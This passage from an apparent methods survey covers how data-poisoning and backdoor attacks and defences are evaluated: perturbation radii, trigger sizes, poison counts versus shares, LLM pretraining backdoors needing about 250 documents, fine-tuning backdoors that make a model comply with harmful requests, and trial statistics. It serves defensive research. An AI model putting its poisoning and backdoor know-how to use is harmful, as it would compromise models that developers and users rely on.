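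Against Witches' Brew, the defence lowered the ASR from 50% to 0% at 8/255 and from 75% to 0% at 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from about 93.5% to 91.5% in both cases. The two results together are much better evidence than either alone, because the defence still stopped the attack when a larger radius made it stronger. The tests did not go beyond 16/255, though, and larger perturbations might survive noise of this size. How hard an attack is to stop also depends on the method used. At 8/255, MetaPoison still succeeded 20% of the time against the defence, compared with 45% without it.

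*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, by the same three researchers, introduces EPIC, a defence that discards training pictures whose effect on the network differs sharply from that of other pictures in their class. EPIC lowered the ASR of Witches' Brew at 8/255 from 45% to 1%, and that of Sleeper Agent at 16/255 from 78.5% to 11.6%. Because both the attack and the radius differ, the higher remaining rate could come from either. For Feature Collision, the researchers kept the ℓ2 penalty because a hard limit of 8/255 would have greatly weakened the attack, so that result has no fixed radius.

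Both papers tested Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network and a poison share of 1%, so their results allow a rough comparison of defences at two radii. In the table, Activation Clustering is a filter that groups training pictures by the activity they cause inside the network and discards suspicious groups. The percentages after "adversarial poisoning" are the share of each batch used as pretend poisons.

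| Defence | ASR at 8/255 (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*) | ASR at 16/255 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 75% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 75% |
| Activation Clustering | 9% | 45% |
| Adversarial poisoning, 25% | 4% | 15% |
| Adversarial poisoning, 50% | 1% | 10% |
| Adversarial poisoning, 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 5% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 0% |

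Activation Clustering looks like a reasonable defence at 8/255, with an ASR of 9%, but almost half the attacks succeed at 16/255. It prevents 64% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed at 8/255 and 40% at 16/255. Deep k-NN prevents a few at 8/255 and none at 16/255. Only EPIC, differentially private training and the strongest adversarial poisoning keep the ASR at 5% or below at both radii, and differentially private training reduces clean accuracy to between 70% and 76%.

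These comparisons are approximate. The networks trained for 40 epochs in the first column and 80 in the second, which probably accounts for some of the rise in the undefended rate. EPIC's settings also differed slightly, and each result at 16/255 comes from only 20 poisoned datasets, so a 5% ASR means one success. Attacks have also improved since 2022. On ImageNet, with 100 poisons at 8/255, Souri and colleagues raised the ASR from 10% with Witches' Brew to 50% with generated base images. A defence that did well at 8/255 in 2022 may not have been tested against the strongest current attack at that radius.

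### How small the limit should be

Schwarzschild and colleagues took the 8/255 radius from research on adversarial examples. They favour a common limit mainly because it makes results comparable. A small radius also tests the claim that clean-label attacks leave pictures looking natural. Souri and colleagues add that people can spot changes of 16/255 more easily, for instance while labelling the data.

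This second reason is weak if nobody looks at the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that checking datasets of millions of web pictures is often infeasible, and that getting past automated filters may matter more to an attacker than looking natural. Even human labellers may not enforce a limit of 8/255, because they are looking for the right label and have little reason to reject a grainy picture.

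Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes values by far more than 8 levels along every sharp edge, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. A regular pattern of 8-level changes may be noticeable in a clear sky and invisible in foliage, although the distance is the same. Some attacks use more than one limit for this reason. In the MetaPoison pictures that Geiping and colleagues tested, individual pixel changes stay within 8/255, but the colour may also shift by 4%.

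The choice of base image also matters, because a radius measures only the distance from that image. Experiments usually draw base images at random from clean data, but a real attacker can choose or create them. With 50 poisons on ImageNet and the same 8/255 limit, Witches' Brew never succeeded from ordinary base images, while the attack with generated base images succeeded in 40% of trials.

Souri and colleagues asked human judges to classify their generated base images. The judges chose the intended class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images. This is more direct evidence that the labels are correct than any pixel distance, but the judges saw the images before the final alteration. They were also asked to name the object, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed tampering.

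The benchmark's radius is still worth keeping as a common reference point, because results at different radii are hard to compare. But testing at that radius alone isn't enough to show that a defence protects data nobody inspects. To support that claim, researchers need to test at increasing radii until the attack almost always succeeds against an undefended model, and to include attacks whose changes aren't disguised. For data that people do inspect, researchers can show the finished poisons to human judges and ask what the pictures show and whether anything looks wrong.

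### Trigger patches

A backdoor attacker also has a budget for the size of the trigger on the test picture. The perturbation radius for the training pictures does not limit the trigger, so a patch can replace black pixels with white ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the patch size for two attacks on CIFAR-10.

| | 3 × 3 pixels | 5 × 5 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture covered | 0.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
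| ASR, hidden-trigger backdoor | 20% | 33% | 69% |
| ASR, clean-label backdoor | 86% | 97% | 100% |

The original 69% result for the hidden-trigger attack is disputed, but the success rate rises with patch size even if the correct figure is 59%. The benchmark fixes the patch size because comparing an attack that uses a 3 × 3 patch with one that uses an 8 × 8 patch would show little about the methods themselves.

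Triggers of the same size can differ in strength. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used the other attack's patch, resized to 3 × 3, in the clean-label backdoor, the backdoor's ASR fell from 86% to 2%.

The design of the patch also affects how well a defence works. Geiping and colleagues tested two 4 × 4 triggers, a patch of random coloured noise and a small Firefox logo. Training the network with random noise patches lowered the ASR from 69.9% to 29.8% for the noise trigger, but only from 79.7% to 66.1% for the logo. Training with patches cut from other pictures lowered the ASR to below 26% for both triggers. A test with the noise trigger alone would have made the two defences look almost equally good. Since the attacker's patch was always 4 × 4, the experiment does not show how well either defence works against larger triggers.

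### Text

Text has no natural equivalent of ε, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The nearest substitute is to count the words that the attacker adds, removes or replaces, much as ℓ0 counts changed pixels. This count is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the verdict. The attacks that rewrite sentences in a poetic or biblical style would need a large budget by this count, even when the result reads naturally.

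Researchers could measure the change to a poisoned sentence by using a language model to convert the original and altered versions into lists of numbers, then calculating the distance between the lists. The limit would then depend on the model, so budgets from papers that used different models would not be comparable. A paper on text poisoning can give the number of changed words, print examples of the poisons, and report how often human readers agree with the label and how often they find the wording suspicious. Those figures do not combine into a single radius, so a curve of ASR against the number of changed words is comparable only between attacks that change text in the same way.

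## How many training examples the attacker may control

Besides the perturbation radius, the attacker has a budget for the number of poisoned examples, which researchers state either as a share of the training set or as a count. The two are interchangeable within one dataset, since 1% of 50,000 images is 500 images, but the choice matters when researchers compare datasets of different sizes.

Suppose attack A needs 200 poisons regardless of the amount of clean data, while attack B needs 1% of the dataset to be poisoned. B then needs 50 poisons in a dataset of 5,000 images, fewer than A, but 500 in a dataset of 50,000, more than A. B would therefore rank first in a test with 5,000 images and 50 poisons, while A would rank first in a test with 50,000 images and 200 poisons.

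### The same share in larger datasets

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the poisoned share alone is enough to describe the budget. They kept the share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. They ran each attack with no defence, under conditions close to those in its original paper. The table shows the ASR at six of the nine sizes they tested.

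| Poisons / training images | Convex Polytope | Feature Collision | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 100% | 46% | 26% | 6% |
| 25 / 2,500 | 98% | 67% | 43% | 2% |
| 100 / 10,000 | 82% | 72% | 55% | 4% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 55% | 72% | 59% | 30% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 43% | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 26% | 78% | 53% | 92% |

Convex Polytope drops from first to last, and the clean-label backdoor rises from last to first. The published error margins imply about 50 trials per result for every attack except the hidden-trigger backdoor, which had 100. Chance could therefore explain the small ups and downs but not the two large trends. Matching the share of training examples the attacker controls is not enough to make attacks on different datasets comparable.

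The experiment does not show that the number of poisons is the right measure instead, because the amount of clean data grew with it. It would be odd to conclude that Convex Polytope gets weaker when the attacker has more poisons. The extra clean images may have diluted the poisons' effect, or hundreds of poisons may be hard to optimise jointly.

The original set-ups also differed in that the clean-label backdoor had to work on a network trained from scratch, while the other attacks used networks already trained on CIFAR-10. Three standard networks trained from scratch on 2,500 images reached only 60% to 69% accuracy, so with small training sets the victim network may have learned too little to pick up the trigger.

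When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with all four attacks in their transfer-learning benchmark, most of the trends disappeared. The clean-label backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5% at any size, and Feature Collision's varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. Only Convex Polytope's still fell, from 33% with 25 poisons to 4% with 500.

They also ran this benchmark with a fixed training set of 2,500 images and a growing number of poisons. Comparing the two experiments shows the effect of clean data when the number of poisons stays the same.

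| Poisons | Feature Collision, 2,500 images | Feature Collision, 1% share | Convex Polytope, 2,500 images | Convex Polytope, 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 59% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| 250 | 93% | 14% | 49% | 2% |

With 250 poisons, Feature Collision succeeded in 93% of trials when the training set had 2,500 images and in 14% when it had 25,000. Part of that gap arises because the smaller set has 250 images per class and the poisons all come from one class, so the attacker had altered every image in it. But clean data also dilutes the poison in these attacks. With 100 poisons, which left some clean images in the class, the ASR still fell from 59% to 23% when the training set grew fourfold.

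### A nearly constant number of documents

Large language models are first trained on a collection of documents to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The size of the collection is usually given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier studies of poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

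Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for 72 models in all.

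The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers had the model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50.

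The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so the result stayed the same even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. The rise in perplexity is an average over 300 prompts rather than an attack success rate, so it does not show how many of the prompts produced gibberish.

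In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. Other runs kept model size fixed and used half or double the clean data, and the attack worked about equally well. But these runs covered only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

Further tests measured an ordinary ASR, using a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, a public 6.9-billion-parameter model, at poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed them densely into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

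They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR. The experiment's design made that result somewhat more likely. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was trained to refuse. The added clean data consisted of harmless requests, which are not directly related to the backdoor. In the image experiments, the extra clean pictures included more examples of the classes that the poisons were meant to confuse. This may partly explain why dilution mattered in the image experiments but not in fine-tuning.

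If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a filter's detection rate is a poor measure of how well it protects a model. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, and attacks with 100 failed in these tests. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the same filter leaves 1,000, which is probably more than enough for the attack to succeed. It would have to catch 96% to leave only 100.

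Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and models far smaller than the largest in use. They also report in an appendix that backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive later training on instructions, although they did not reproduce the full process used for commercial models. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor.

### Replications and objections since then

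The finding has held up for fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 models with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. They found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and near that threshold the result depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range of Souly and colleagues. The results also show that the threshold does not carry over between settings, since 750 is three times the 250 that Souly and colleagues reported.

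*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Like Schwarzschild and colleagues, it enlarged the dataset while keeping the share of poisoned examples fixed. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. Success for the clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 followed a similar course, staying near zero up to 200 poisons and then rising steeply.

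The main objection is that the backdoor tested was too simple to settle the question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that gibberish is a very simple target, and that success with 250 documents does not prove that the same number could install a complex behaviour in a much larger model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) supports this caution with a test of a more complex behaviour on a 4-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 100 billion tokens. At a poison share of 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, the ASR after the final stage of training was 20%, even though one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. Souly and colleagues needed only 420,000 poisoned tokens for their gibberish backdoor. The comparison is loose, because the later experiment used one seed and measured success after further training, but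 it suggests that the count needed depends heavily on the behaviour.

Some attacks strengthen gradually as the attacker adds poison, with no threshold. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in simulated public discussions to make models favour one of two rival names. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. For a goal like this, a curve of preference against poisoning rate is more informative than a single "number of poisons needed". Dilution can still work as a defence. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean data can weaken its fine-tuning attack if the defender has enough trusted data.

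Damage to a model's general quality is a different matter again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on poisoned and on clean text. Write s for the poison share. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

(perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C sᵃ

where C and a are fitted numbers. Standard smooth models predict a = 2, so that halving the share would quarter the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The share is a natural unit for such indiscriminate harm, but even here it does not determine the result alone.

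Theory partly explains why poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) mathematically analyses a single artificial neuron trained on data of which a share s is poisoned. As s shrinks, the trigger strength needed for success grows as s^(−1/2) if the neuron relies on fixed features, but only as s^(−1/4) if it learns its own features, as modern networks do. Cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times as strong instead of 100 times. This explains a weak dependence on the share, but not why a constant number of poisoned examples would suffice, and a result for one neuron may not carry over to a language model.

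### The shares that defence papers test

In the survey by Abad and colleagues, papers on backdoor defences most often test poison shares of 1% and 5%. About 5% of the papers test a share of 0.5%, and about 10% test a share of 20%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers prefer shares of 5% or less because they have in mind an outsider who can slip in only a few examples and must avoid notice. A malicious company that trains the model itself has no such limit, so a defence against it needs to be tested at high shares too.

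The share of training examples that an evaluation lets the attacker poison can determine whether the attack works. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, several image triggers did poorly at 1%, but all of them reached a consistently high ASR at about 5%.

The table shows how the ASR, averaged over attacks and architectures, changed with the share of training examples the attacker controlled in the CIFAR-100 experiments of Abad and colleagues. Spectral Signatures removes training examples with unusual internal representations, PDB and CBD change the training process, and I-BAU repairs the trained model.

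| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| CBD | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |

Metasift would rank ahead of Trap and Replace in a paper that tested only 0.5% poisoning, but behind it in one that tested only 5%. More surprisingly, the last three defences do not get steadily worse as the share of poisoned examples increases.

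The mix of attacks may explain the fall for PDB. Narcissus could not exceed a share of 1%, so the averages at 5% and 20% probably leave it out. If the other four attacks averaged 22.0% against PDB at both 1% and 5%, an ASR of 95.5% for Narcissus would produce the table's 36.7% average at 1%. This is plausible because Narcissus did get past PDB in these experiments. Readers of an average over attacks should check that every column includes the same attacks.

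The explanation does not account for every change. Trap and Replace improves between 0.5% and 1%, although Narcissus was present at both rates, and CBD gets much worse between 5% and 20%, although Narcissus was presumably absent at both. Some of this may be chance, but a real effect is also possible, because a larger group of poisons can form a clearer pattern for a defence to find. A defence that holds at 20% may not hold at 0.5%, so researchers have to test both.

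The same share also gives different numbers of poisoned pictures in different datasets. A 0.5% share is 250 pictures in CIFAR-100 but more than 5,000 in ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues found most defences fragile on ImageNet-1K even at low shares, and attributed this to its larger, more varied pictures. If the number of poisoned pictures also matters, the twentyfold increase may explain part of the difference.

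### How much an attacker could realistically control

To estimate a realistic budget, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 5 of the frog pictures, 14 of the dog pictures and 6 to 9 for every other class. Someone who controlled that source could poison 5% to 14% of a class, or about 0.5% to 1.4% of a dataset with ten equal classes. The transfer-learning benchmark allows 25 poisons among the 250 pictures of a class, which Schwarzschild and colleagues call a large budget. This 10% is more than the largest source supplied for nine of the ten classes.

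The estimate assumes that the attacker controls a single source, but one person can post on many sites or open many accounts. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training corpus. That is well over a thousand times the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data that 250 documents made up.

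A clean-label attack that only alters existing images of one class cannot poison a larger share of the dataset than that class makes up. This limit kept Narcissus to 1% of CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Classes | Share if the whole class is poisoned | Share if 10% of the class is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 0.1% | about 0.01% |

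Schwarzschild and colleagues noted that the last figure is far below the shares in most of the literature. It is also one fiftieth of the smallest non-zero share that Abad and colleagues tested. On ImageNet-1K, a clean-label attack of this kind could not reach 0.5%, whatever the attacker's resources. The attacker could lift this limit by adding new pictures to the class, but reaching 0.5% would make the class about six times its normal size, which an owner could easily notice.

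### Budgets stated in time

Both the share and the count assume that something stops the attacker from adding more. In 2023, Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argued that often nothing does, since posting another thousand items costs little. They proposed to limit when the attacker is active, and to allow any number of insertions and deletions within that time. If each example carries the date on which it became available, two numbers describe the attack:

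earliness = end of data collection − date of first poison + 1

duration = date of last poison − date of first poison + 1

Suppose a company collects data from January to December, and the attacker is active from July to September. In months, the earliness is 12 − 7 + 1 = 6 and the duration is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3. The attacker may choose when to post but must not be able to forge the dates.

Their benchmark contains 191,939 headlines from the *HuffPost* news site, published over 71 months in 41 categories. From the 37th month on, a model trained on all earlier months predicts each new headline's category. The score is the share of the 91,329 test headlines that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly under any attack of a given earliness or duration.

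They also built a simple defence, temporal aggregation, which trains a new model every month on the data from the last n months and takes a vote among the latest k models. An attack lasting d months can affect at most d + n − 1 of the models, however many poisons it uses. With n = 1 and k = 24, the three-month attack can affect at most three of the 24 votes. The proof works like that of Deep Partition Aggregation, with months in place of the random-looking parts.

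This budget suits services that retrain regularly on dated material, such as a news or spam classifier. It protects poorly against a patient attacker, because one poisoned example a month for six years uses up the entire budget. News topics also change, so the older models may not have been trained on a new category. Training dozens of separate copies of a large language model would be far too expensive.

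### What to report

A paper on a defence should state the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training set, the size of that set and the size of the class that the poisons come from. All four fit in one line, such as "500 poisoned images, which are 1% of the 50,000 training images and 10% of the 5,000 in their class". For text, the paper should give the number of documents and the number of tokens, and describe how the poisons were spread through training. It should also state whether the poisons replaced clean examples or were added to them.

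No experiment can vary the count, the share or the dataset size alone, because changing one always changes at least one of the others. To find out whether the count or the share matters for a given attack, a researcher can repeat the original run twice, once with the same number of poisons and ten times the clean data, and once with ten times as much of both. The count describes the budget better if the ASR does not fall in the first repeat, and the share does if the ASR falls in the first but not in the second.

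A defence that filters the data changes both the number of poisons and their share of the training set. Suppose it removes 400 of the 500 poisons and 10,000 of the 49,500 clean images. The number of poisons falls by 80%, to 100, but their share falls by about 75%, from 1% to about 0.25%. Publishing both figures lets readers compare the defended model with an undefended one that received 100 poisons from the start, and see whether the filter did more than reduce the number of poisons.

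## How many trials a claim needs

The number of trials needed depends on the claim. Ten can be enough to show that an attack gets past a defence, but showing that one defence is slightly better than another can take hundreds. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over ten trials will be wrong by 20 percentage points or more in about a third of experiments.

### How many trials papers run

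The early attack papers ran few trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the 30 trials of Feature Collision and the 50 of Convex Polytope always used the same pretrained networks. The paper on the hidden-trigger backdoor chose its pairs at random but showed only ten trials on CIFAR-10. The 2021 benchmark raised the number to 100, or 25 for networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet. In 2024, Souri and colleagues went back to ten random pairs of target and poison class, so a single success changes most of their targeted results by ten percentage points.

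Recent papers differ in what they count as a trial and in how many trials they run. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which tests backdoor defences for intrusion detectors that several parties train together without pooling their data, uses six random seeds per result. *TARE* (2026), which measures how much accuracy backdoor defences lose, uses five seeds, and eleven for some results. *Phantom Transfer* reports one training run for each combination of model, attack goal and defence. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) explains that repeating all its attacks would have taken too much computation on a single graphics processor.

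Trials take much less computation when the attacker plants false documents in a collection that a language model consults, because nobody has to retrain the model. Each question to the system can be a trial. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence against this kind of poisoning, used 50 questions per dataset in its main test and 100 in a later one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used 150 questions about British building rules and ran each defence configuration three times.

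Computing time is a serious argument for running few trials of attacks on training data. The 2,798 successful runs of Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each. Running each of them ten times would have taken more than four and a half years. Schwarzschild and colleagues call their 100 trials a compromise between thoroughness and practicality.

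A few trials are also enough when the effect is very large. If an attack succeeds in all ten trials without a defence and in none of ten with it, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

### The uncertainty in one success rate

Let X be 1 if a trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the true probability of success. The average of X is p. Since X² = X, the average of X² is also p, and the variance of X is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of successes in N trials has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the number of successes by N gives the success rate and divides the variance by N². The square root of the result is the standard error:

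SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The true success rate p is unknown, so researchers use the measured rate p̂ to calculate the standard error (SE). Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of Feature Collision and 92 succeeded, which gives a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 points. When there are many trials and the rate is not close to 0% or 100%, p̂ ± 1.96 SE is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Here it runs from 86.7% to 97.3%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials.

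This simple interval fails when an attack rarely or never succeeds, which is the result a good defence should produce. If the attack fails in all ten trials, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the attack can never work.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. Solving for the two ends gives, with z = 1.96,

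[ p̂ + z²/2N ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the value of p at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have only a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit is the value at which a result as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a 2.5% chance. With no successes, the chance of the observed result is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the upper limit is

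p_upper = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

If an attack fails in every trial, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for its success rate is 30.8% after ten trials and 3.6% after 100. An attack that has failed ten times in a row could therefore still succeed almost a third of the time.

| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
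| 5 of 10 | 19.0% to 81.0% | 23.7% to 76.3% | 18.7% to 81.3% |
| 8 of 10 | 55.2% to 104.8% | 49.0% to 94.3% | 44.4% to 97.5% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval covers it about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider because of their guarantee. Either is suitable for a paper on defences, but the guarantee makes Clopper-Pearson the safer choice for a claim that a defence stops an attack.

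The row for 0 of 20 applies to the test in which Geiping and colleagues' adversarial poisoning defence lowered the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 0%. That is a large improvement, but the true rate with the defence could still be as high as 16.8%. By the same formula, an upper limit below 5% requires 72 trials without a success, and one below 1% requires 368.

Schwarzschild and colleagues normally report one standard error on each side of the success rate, which makes roughly a 68% interval. If there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they set the success rate p to 1/2 in the standard error formula, because this gives the largest possible value. With 100 trials, that value is 5 points, so they reported "100.0 ± 5.0" when Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all 100 white-box transfer trials on TinyImageNet.

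The upper end of that interval is 105%, which is impossible. The lower end is 95%, slightly below the Clopper-Pearson limit of 96.4%, so the margin here is more cautious than a 95% interval. With 25 trials, the same rule gives a margin of 10 points, so the interval for an attack that never succeeded ends at 10%, below the Clopper-Pearson limit of 13.7%. The confidence level therefore varies between entries, and the notation doesn't show it. The margin also changes abruptly at the cut-off. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, it is 5.00 points with four successes in 100 trials and 2.37 points with six.

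### Comparing two success rates

Suppose an attack succeeds in eight of ten trials without a defence and in five of ten with one. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a useless defence would produce a difference at least this large. If the defence made no difference, the 13 successes could equally well have fallen on any 13 of the 20 trials, which allows 77,520 arrangements. In 27,120 of them, the split between the two groups is at least as uneven as 8 to 5. The p-value is therefore 27,120 / 77,520 = 0.35, or about a third of such experiments.

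Souri and colleagues ran ten trials of their targeted attack without a defence and ten against each of three defences. The attack succeeded in 70% of trials (seven of ten) without a defence, 50% (five) with either Spectral Signatures or differentially private training, and 40% (four) with a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of pictures. The difference between seven and four successes gives a p-value of 0.37, and the difference between seven and five gives 0.65. The experiment shows that the attack often gets past all three defences, but it cannot show which defence is best, or even that any of them helps.

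Researchers can work out beforehand how many trials they need. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a test at the 5% level has 80% power when the number of trials in each group is about

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50% and 30%, this gives 93 trials with the defence and 93 without it. Fisher's test is more conservative and needs about ten more trials in each group.

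| True rate without the defence | True rate with the defence | Trials in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

At an hour and a half per run, 186 runs take more than 11 days. That is feasible for one defence and one attack but not for a grid of thousands of combinations. The last row of the table shows why papers can rarely rank good defences. When two defences both keep the attack success rate at 10% or below, even 100 trials each are usually too few to tell them apart.

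The same arithmetic can test the benchmark paper's claim that success rates "change dramatically" when class pairs are random. As evidence, Schwarzschild and colleagues reran two attacks with the class pairs used in the original papers. Feature Collision succeeded in 92% of trials with random pairs and in 80% with frogs as base images and planes as targets. Convex Polytope succeeded in 88% with random pairs and in 83% with ships and frogs.

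With 100 trials per result, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.024 for Feature Collision's 12-point difference, so that difference is probably real, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. The p-value for Convex Polytope's 5-point difference is 0.42, so chance could easily explain it. Neither difference is dramatic. Both attacks also did slightly worse on the original pairs, so these results don't suggest that the original papers picked easy ones. The general claim may still be true, since Xu and colleagues found large differences between targets and labels, but these two comparisons are weak evidence for it.

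### What counts as an independent trial

All the formulas so far assume independent trials, meaning that once the true rate is known, the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Repeated runs on the same target break this assumption if the paper's claim is about targets in general, because a target that is easy to attack will tend to produce a success every time.

Suppose a researcher attacks T targets and trains m networks for each. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same target. The runs are then worth

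n_eff = Tm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent trials. With ten targets, eight runs each and a correlation of 0.6, this is 80 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 80 / 5.2, or about 15. More runs on the same ten targets would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed T/r, which is 16.7. Eighty runs on 80 different targets would count in full and cost the same amount of training. Repeated runs are still the right choice for a claim about those ten targets alone, or for measuring how much targets differ.

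In backdoor tests the same mistake can be far larger. If the trigger works on 12% of 9,000 test pictures, the simple formula gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points. That margin accounts for the choice of test pictures but not for variation between training runs, because all 9,000 answers come from one run.

The two sources of variation can be separated. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ASR between training runs, R the number of runs and n the number of triggered pictures per run. If each run uses different pictures, the standard error of the average is about

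√( σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn) )

More pictures cannot replace more training runs. With σ = 10 points and p = 12%, one run with 9,000 pictures has a standard error of 10.0 points, while the average of five runs with 100 pictures each has a standard error of 4.7 points.

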